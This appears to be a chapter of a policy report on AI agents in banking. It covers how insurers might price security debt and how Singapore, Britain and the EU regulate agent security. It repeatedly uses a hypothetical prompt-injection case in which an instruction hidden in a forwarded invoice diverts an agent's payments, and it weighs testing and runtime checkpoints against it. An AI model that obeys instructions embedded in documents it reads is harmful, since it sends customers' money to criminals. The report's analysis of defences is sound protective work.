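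| Insurance line and year of results | Insurers | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (2022) | 193 | 88% | Using, planning or exploring AI |
| Home (2023) | 194 | 70% | Using, planning or exploring AI |
| Life (2023) | 161 | 58% | Using, planning or exploring AI |
| Health (2025) | 93 | 84% | Already using AI |

These figures provide little evidence about LLMs. They include ordinary machine learning, and three of the four surveys count insurers that were only considering it. The surveys cover mostly larger companies, and the car insurers answered before today's LLM products existed. They also relied on insurers' descriptions of their own controls.

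In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told state supervisors that AI agents were still mostly in early pilots because insurers were cautious about operations and regulation. Most of the deployments Imsirovic had seen were in lower-stakes roles, such as answering common questions or helping with research. Imsirovic based this on conversations with insurers, and AM Best has no formal process for collecting such data.

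When Imsirovic asked insurers about governance, their most consistent answer was that a human was in the loop, but few had documents to support their answers. An examiner could ask for cases in which an adjuster overruled the claims tool. If an insurer has thousands of claims and no such cases, its adjusters probably approve whatever the tool suggests. For an agent that pays claims, AM Best would look for tested permissions, logs, a way to return to a safe state, and a person with the authority to override the agent.

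Imsirovic also described how an insurer can build up security debt without rushing. After a successful pilot, more people begin using the tool, and the company later realises that it never adjusted its procedures for wider use. The claims tool might start by summarising files for adjusters, then recommend a queue, then trigger payments, with no single change large enough to prompt a new review. Competitive pressure could speed this up, but enthusiasm for the tool would be enough to cause it. Imsirovic was more worried about insurers new to AI than about early adopters, which have had longer to develop controls.

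Insurers may not stay cautious. The head of the standards body ACORD said that some are starting to look towards agents and automation (Blosfield, 2026, *Insurance AI's Next Test*). Allstate's chief executive, Tom Wilson, has announced a personal agentic assistant for customers (Hemenway, 2026, *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*). This gives rivals a product to compete with, and a later study could compare how long they take to review their own.

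### Whether insurance could put a price on security debt

Insurers also sell cover against cyberattacks and legal claims, including to banks. If an insurer charged a bank more for releasing an untested AI agent, the bank would pay for its security debt every year rather than only after an incident.

Insurance can also make the problem worse. In the earlier two-bank game, a bank gained 1 by rushing, and an expected incident cost of 2 was enough to make it review. If an insurer pays the whole cost of any incident and charges careful and careless banks the same premium, rushing again gains a bank 1 at no extra cost, and both banks rush. Both review if the insurer charges a rushing bank 2 more, or if a deductible leaves each bank with more than half of its incident cost. The insurer needs to know whether a bank rushed to adjust its premium, but not to apply a deductible.

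The most visible change so far is that some policies now exclude AI altogether. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. For professional liability and directors' policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A bank with that exclusion in its professional liability policy could lose cover if its AI assistant gave thousands of customers the wrong fee.

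When an insurance policy excludes losses caused by AI, a bank that tested its AI assistant for months gets no more cover for those losses than one that did no testing. The exclusion may still encourage review because the bank bears the cost of an incident, but only if the managers who set launch dates know what the policy excludes.

Exclusions appeal to insurers partly because many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 500 banks, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million AI loss in a year. It expects to pay $5 million. If the losses are independent, it will pay $10 million or less in about 99 years out of 100. If all the banks use one LLM and losses occur only when a flaw in it affects them all, the insurer will pay nothing in most years but has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $500 million. The average is the same, but the second case could ruin a small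 insurer, however careful each bank has been.

Cyber policies are a better place to look for a price on security debt, since they cover data breaches and some kinds of theft. Many neither include nor exclude AI explicitly. If an employee uploaded customer records to an unapproved tool, as at Community Bank, a typical policy might well pay for notices and legal claims. Coverage for diverted payments is less certain. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording that covers security failures caused by AI and fraudulent payment instructions sent through deepfakes, which are convincing fake voices or videos. The wording clearly helps a bank whose employee obeys a fake call from the chief executive. It might not apply if the bank's own AI agent follows fraudulent instructions in an invoice.

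Underwriters learn about an applicant's security from questionnaires, scans of its internet-facing systems and past claims. An applicant that gives false answers can lose its coverage. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

The answers can also predict losses. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' questionnaires with their claims and found that firms which patched serious flaws within a week were about half as likely to have an incident. Patching may not explain the whole difference, since careful firms probably do many other things well, but an underwriter can still use the answer to set a price.

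AI agents are harder to assess. An external scan cannot show which tools an agent is allowed to use or how it responds to a doctored invoice. An insurer can ask in a questionnaire whether a bank tests for prompt injection, but a bank that tried ten attacks and one that tried 30,000 could both honestly answer yes. Insurers also have few past AI claims to learn from. A policy usually lasts a year, during which a vendor may replace the model several times.

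The underwriter could require an independent attack test in return for a discount, as long as the test costs less than the discount saves. If a small bank pays $60,000 a year for cyber cover, a 20 per cent discount would save it $12,000, far less than the $50,000 a good test might cost. The same discount would save $1 million for a large bank that pays $5 million, but a manager who expects an early launch to earn $10 million might give up the discount. It would probably work best for medium-sized banks, or if a vendor paid for one test and shared the results with every customer. A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company is trying something similar by combining a standard for AI agents with testing and insurance.

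Competition among insurers also limits what they can demand from customers. Cyber premiums fell in 2024 and 2025 as insurers competed for business, and an underwriter who insists on an expensive test may lose the customer to one who does not. The underwriter faces much the same choice as a bank's security reviewer before a launch.

Public filings could show whether insurers have begun to price AI security. For a 2019 study, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues collected more than 235 cyber insurance policies from state insurance departments and found that insurers set prices in very different ways, with some relying mainly on the applicant's size. A researcher could repeat the study and look for discounts for attack testing or surcharges for AI agents that move money. The filings would be incomplete because specialist "surplus lines" insurers, which sell a good deal of cyber cover, generally do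 not have to file their prices.

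## Rules for AI agents in Singapore, Britain and the European Union

The US guidance on model risk leaves out AI agents, and the US examiners' framework that covers them is optional for banks. Supervisors in Singapore, Britain and the European Union have stronger tools, although few of their rules mention agents.

Suppose an international bank wants to launch the same agent in Singapore, London and Frankfurt. The agent answers customers' questions, reads the invoices they forward and pays their bills, using a model the bank rents from a US developer. Three weeks before launch, a security tester finds that an instruction hidden in an invoice diverts the payment in 1 in 200 attempts. The launch manager wants to release the agent on time and fix the flaw in the next version.

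### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and its supervisor of banks and insurers, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. They would cover a bank as small as Community Bank, which the US guidance on model risk would normally leave out.

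Under the guidelines, a bank's board and senior managers should oversee AI risks and make clear who is accountable for them (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The bank is also accountable for AI that other companies develop, operate or provide (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*). If the agent sent a customer's money to a criminal, the bank could not excuse itself by blaming the US developer.

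Under MAS's 2025 draft, which the law firm Baker McKenzie summarised, a bank would enter the agent in an inventory and rate its risk by at least its impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. The bank would rate the risk twice, first ignoring its controls and then taking them into account. The first rating is useful under commercial pressure because it shows how much depends on a control such as the customer's confirmation screen. A manager who later wants to remove that screen will find it harder to call the change minor.

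The draft called for an independent review of the agent before its release, as well as a technology and cybersecurity review. Having both reviews would make it harder for validators and security staff to leave attack testing to each other. The draft also covered changes after release, contingency plans for high-risk systems and periodic reviews of the combined risk from all the bank's AI. The OCC's November framework does not call for banks to add up their AI risk.

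The draft excluded tools that only follow prewritten rules. It would not cover a bill-paying program with no LLM, although the OCC counts such a program as an agent. Singapore's general technology rules would still apply to the program.

Those general rules, which MAS issues as "notices", are the binding part of the Singaporean system. MAS cannot fine a bank simply for departing from guidelines, though it can take the departure into account when it judges how risky the bank is. The notice on technology risk requires a bank to protect customers' information from unauthorised access, tell MAS within an hour of discovering a serious incident, and keep unplanned downtime of each critical system to no more than four hours in any 12 months. A separate notice on cyber hygiene covers basics such as security patches and administrators' accounts. Neither notice specifies how to test an agent against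 prompt injection.

In November 2023, MAS also barred DBS, the country's largest bank, from making non-essential IT changes for six months, so that the bank could concentrate on repairs after repeated failures of its digital services. The failures were outages, not attacks, and did not involve AI agents. But a supervisor can limit security debt in the same way, by stopping non-essential releases until repairs catch up. A launch manager who knows this has a reason to fix the invoice flaw before launch.

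The new guidelines will take time to have a similar effect. Banks should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability by 7 October 2028. The life-cycle controls include checks before release, so a bank that launched its agent in December 2026 could wait 22 months before it had to show MAS that it met those expectations. If the developer replaced the model every four months, the agent would have changed five times by then. MAS allowed the delay so that banks could build proper procedures, but it also gives a bank in a hurry a reason to launch early and do its reviews later.

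The trade group ASIFMA (2026) supported the aims of MAS's draft but objected that its scope was too broad and would burden tools with little impact. A bank that has to list and rate a program for tidying up meeting notes has less time for one that moves money. MAS's answer is proportionality, meaning that banks should do more for riskier uses. That is sensible, but it leaves the bank to decide which uses are risky.

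### Singapore's plans for agents

MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents. Meanwhile, MAS has worked with firms on voluntary tools. In March 2026 it announced a handbook on managing AI risk, written by a group of firms and covering agentic AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). In July, MAS and a group of firms published a more technical proposal, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR).

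SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its action. The checkpoint compares the proposed action with the agent's mandate and risk limits, and records it before the agent acts, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). Firms have tried this in payments, wealth management and compliance work. Such a checkpoint suits the bank's agent because ordinary software would not follow instructions hidden in an invoice.

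The checkpoint can stop more diverted payments when the mandate is more precise. If a customer allows the agent to pay household bills of up to $500, the checkpoint blocks a diverted payment of $5,000 but not one of $400. It would block both if the mandate also named the accounts the agent may pay.

MAS is also working on agents that customers bring from outside. *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that on 19 November its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers not to give agents their login details. Chia pointed out that a bank cannot tell whether an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is following its instructions. He also asked, without answering, who is responsible when an agent goes beyond those instructions.

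MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol to settle part of this. An agent would identify itself to the bank and state whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The bank would then decide what the agent could do and give it a separate secure channel. The protocol resembles Meta's planned Poppy standard but is less likely to favour one company's agent, because a supervisor is leading the work. It would also give banks less excuse to refuse every outside agent on security grounds. But, like an access token, it would not stop a genuine agent from being deceived by a false invoice.

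The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) will run a sandbox (a supervised trial) in which companies' AI agents move money between accounts and customers' agents make payments. Participating banks would check each agent's identity and authority before carrying out its instructions. If MAS published how often the agents made mistakes, other supervisors would have better evidence than they now have from simulated banks.

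### Britain

Britain has chosen to apply existing rules to AI in finance rather than write separate ones. Two supervisors apply them. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees the treatment of customers and the conduct of markets.

The closest British equivalent to the US guidance on model risk is the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The PRA expects banks to identify their models, govern them, develop them carefully, validate them independently and limit the damage when they go wrong, but these expectations are not binding rules. The statement's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a program that writes letters can count, whereas the US definition requires a quantitative estimate. SS1/23 does not mention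 AI agents, but the bank's agent would probably fall under it. The statement applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, and most small banks do not have that permission.

The binding rules are more general. The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. In the London launch, the tester's finding is strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Choosing not to test would be a poor defence, because the FCA also considers what a firm could reasonably have been expected to know. Researchers have published so much about prompt injection that a bank could hardly claim not to know about it.

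British banks must also identify their important services, decide how much disruption each can tolerate, and show that they can stay within that limit. A bank using the agent would therefore have to plan how customers would pay their bills if it had to switch the agent off. But the rules deal mainly with interruptions, and an agent that sends one payment in 200 to a criminal undetected does not cause one.

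Britain differs most in that its supervisors can hold an individual to account. Under the Senior Managers regime, a named executive is responsible for each main area of a bank, and supervisors can fine or ban an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a 2018 move to a new computer system that locked many customers out of their accounts. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB properly managed its main supplier for the project.

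Like the launch in London, the case involved a new system, an outside supplier and a decision to go ahead. It shows that general rules can apply to such decisions without naming the technology. But the fine was small compared with senior bankers' pay and came five years later, so it may not deter many managers.

British refund rules may do more to change the bank's incentives. Banks must normally refund payments that a customer did not authorise. Since October 2024 they must also refund most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a payment, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. If the agent sent 500 payments of £2,000 to criminals and the second rule applied, the bank that released the agent would bear about £500,000 of the £1 million loss. That rule might not apply, because the fraudster tricked the agent and not the customer. But if the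 customer never authorised the payments, the bank would normally owe the whole refund. British customers therefore seem less likely than American ones to bear the loss, and British banks have more reason to prevent it.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. More than three-quarters of British financial firms were already using AI.

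The MPs wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how its consumer rules apply to AI, and how much senior managers should understand about the AI systems they answer for. They did not ask for a new law on AI. The FCA's explanation would help the launch manager and the security reviewer, because the duty to take "reasonable steps" is hard to apply three weeks before a launch and they may have quite different ideas of what it means.

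The committee also wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests for an AI-related shock. Such a test could show what would happen if one developer's model failed and caused many banks' agents to fail, which no bank can find out alone.

In its third recommendation, the committee urged the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. These are companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. British supervisors have had powers over them since January 2025, but only after the Treasury has designated them, and it had designated none when the committee reported a year later. Without a designation, the supervisors would have to deal with the US developer mainly through the bank.

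The Bank of England replied that it had already taken steps to assess the risks of AI and strengthen the financial system, and that it would consider the recommendations. The FCA said it would review them. It had previously argued that the technology moves too fast for AI-specific rules. That month it began a review of how AI could change retail finance in the longer term, including through agents that act for consumers. The FCA also runs a scheme that helps firms test AI products before wider use. A bank in the scheme could get an opinion on the invoice flaw before launching, but joining is voluntary and the banks most inclined to rush may not apply.

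The description "wait and see" is therefore only partly fair. The supervisors had already imposed binding duties on firms and had enforced them over a badly managed technology project. But they had not told firms what those duties required of an AI agent, and until they do, each bank can choose an interpretation that lets it launch on schedule.

### The European Union's technology law

The EU's main rules on the security of a bank's AI agent come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. As an EU regulation, it binds firms directly in every member state. DORA has no special rules for AI agents, but it covers the software and suppliers they depend on.

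DORA addresses the dispute in Frankfurt more directly than the US guidance does. Under its detailed rules, a bank must test and approve systems before using them, with more testing for more important systems. The people who approve a change must also be independent of those who request it, so the launch manager cannot sign off the release alone. The rules do not specify a test for prompt injection or an acceptable failure rate, so an independent approver could still accept 1 diversion in 200.

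Banks must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Some larger firms, selected by supervisors, must also undergo a harder test at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attacks on live systems. Such a test might reveal how an invoice could mislead the agent. The bank would still need to run smaller tests after each update to the model.

The bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final one within a month of the fuller report. The classification depends on several criteria, such as whether the incident hit critical services, how many customers it affected and whether it cost the bank more than €100,000. If the agent diverted €1 million and the bank refunded its customers,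 the incident would pass the cost threshold. The incident would still have to meet other criteria, but the bank would be more likely to have to report it than a large US bank, whose duty to give notice within 36 hours depends mainly on disruption.

DORA also legally requires much of what JPMorgan's security chief asked of suppliers. Contracts must cover where the supplier keeps data, how it returns the data, how it helps with incidents and when the bank may end the contract. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs an exit plan and rights to inspect and audit the supplier. These rules give a small bank a much stronger bargaining position, because it can tell a vendor that it is not allowed to sign without these terms, though it may still lack the staff to use its rights.

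The EU goes further with suppliers that matter to the whole financial system. Its three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets designate critical technology suppliers and oversee them directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not the specialist model developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Google also develops its own models, however, and all three cloud companies sell access to models. The authorities must update the list every year, so they could add a developer if enough banks come to depend on its models.

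If the bank in Frankfurt rents its model through one of those clouds, the overseers can inspect the cloud company, but they have no equivalent power over the model's developer unless it has also been designated. If the bank rents directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, it has to rely on its contract.

If a designated supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseers can impose daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with turnover of €365 billion a year, that would be up to €10 million a day. They cannot fine a supplier merely for rejecting a recommendation. National supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or stop using the service, but this would be hard to do with a cloud company that half the industry uses.

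### The EU's AI Act

The EU also has a law specifically on AI, the AI Act of 2024, which sets the strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. In finance, these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that set prices or assess risks for individuals in life and health insurance, but not systems that detect financial fraud. The Act covers AI agents because its definition of AI allows for different degrees of autonomy, but it has no separate category for agents.

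Under the EU's AI Act, an agent that pays bills is not high-risk merely because it can move money. It would probably become high-risk if the bank later let it decide which customers may have an overdraft, because it would then be assessing their credit. Among other requirements, it would then need to resist attempts to manipulate it through its inputs. Legislators were mainly worried about people being wrongly refused a loan or overcharged for insurance. That concern is reasonable, but the resulting rules fit security poorly because their security requirements cover a credit model that cannot send a payment but not an agent that could empty an account.

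The EU planned to apply its high-risk duties, which cover credit scoring, from 2 August 2026, but its lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. National financial supervisors will generally enforce the duties for banks, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Two other parts of the Act affect the bank's agent sooner. Customers must be told that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Since August 2025, the Act has also placed duties directly on developers of general-purpose models. They must tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them against attacks, secure them and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since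 August 2026.

The US developer therefore answers to a European authority, even though it is not a designated supplier under DORA. That helps the bank, but the bank still has to test its own agent because the developer does not control the agent's permissions or the payment software.

### What the two central banks asked of banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's most important banks, so it would be the main supervisor for the Frankfurt launch if the bank is large enough there. In its priorities for 2026 to 2028, the ECB planned to look more closely at how banks use AI, especially generative AI. It wants to know whether banks' governance and risk controls keep up with their plans for the technology.

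During 2026 the ECB and the Bank of England also pressed banks to prepare for attackers with powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find software flaws quickly. This work concerns a bank's old systems at least as much as its new agents, and it requires the same staff. An engineer who is patching a 20-year-old payment system is not available to separate an agent's commands from the text it reads. If the agent's launch date does not move, pressure from supervisors to repair old security debt could lead the bank to add new debt through the agent.

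### Whether rules should name the technology

The three systems differ less in their demands on a bank than in how clearly they connect those demands to an agent.

| Question | Singapore | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What binds the bank on security? | Notices on technology risk and cyber hygiene | Consumer Duty, operational resilience rules and senior managers' duties | DORA, plus the AI Act for high-risk systems |
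| Which text names AI agents? | The AI guidelines, which do not bind | None of the main rules | Neither DORA nor the AI Act has specific rules for them |
| Who can act against the bank? | MAS | PRA and FCA | National supervisors and, for the largest euro-area banks, the ECB |
| Who can act against the US developer? | MAS, mainly through the bank | PRA and FCA, mainly through the bank unless the Treasury designates the developer | The Commission under the AI Act, and DORA's overseers if they designate it |

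Supporters of general rules can point out that customers need protection from losing money, whatever kind of program loses it. If a rule covers only "AI agents", banks have a reason to argue about the definition. A bank could call its product workflow automation, or replace the LLM with fixed rules that pay false invoices just as readily. Definitions also become outdated quickly. MAS will have taken almost three years from its first draft to the date when banks should meet all of its guidelines, and the agents of 2028 may work quite differently from those of 2025.

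Two EU payment rules designed for ordinary fraud may together protect customers who use AI agents better than anything in the AI Act, provided that the bank shows its warnings to the customer and not only to the agent. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare a payee's name with the account number before sending a transfer in euros. If a doctored invoice gives a plumber's name with a criminal's account number, the names will not match and the bank must warn the customer. EU law also generally requires customers to approve the amount and payee of an online payment, with exceptions for small payments and trusted payees.

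Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, asked why anyone would give an AI agent looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). Banks already limit what a junior employee may pay without a second signature, and they could start by giving AI agents the same limit.

But a limit on each payment that is adequate for a junior employee may be far too loose for an agent. An employee who falls for a false invoice affects one payment, and a colleague may notice, whereas wording that deceives one agent may deceive thousands of customers' agents within minutes. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together supervisors from the major economies, warned in June 2026 that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

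Specific rules also help reviewers who have to object to a launch. The reviewer in London can cite only the Consumer Duty, and so must persuade the manager that one diversion in 200 is "foreseeable harm" and that a payment limit is not a sufficient answer. If a rule barred an agent from paying new payees until an independent team had attacked it with hidden instructions, the argument would be much shorter, both at this bank and at its rivals. A bank that reads a general duty strictly may lose time to less strict rivals. A specific test that supervisors check holds all banks to the same minimum.

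Banks may then do only the minimum. If a rule required an attack test without describing it, a bank could comply by running ten copied attacks. A list of required attacks would soon be out of date.

General rules seem better for deciding who pays for a loss and which executive answers for it, because those questions do not depend on how the program works. Rules on testing need more detail, which supervisors can provide in guidance they revise every year. That guidance could cover any system that reads text from strangers and can also move money or reach private records, whether or not the bank calls it an agent. The supervisor would need to check the test results before launch, or at least be able to stop releases afterwards, as MAS did at DBS.
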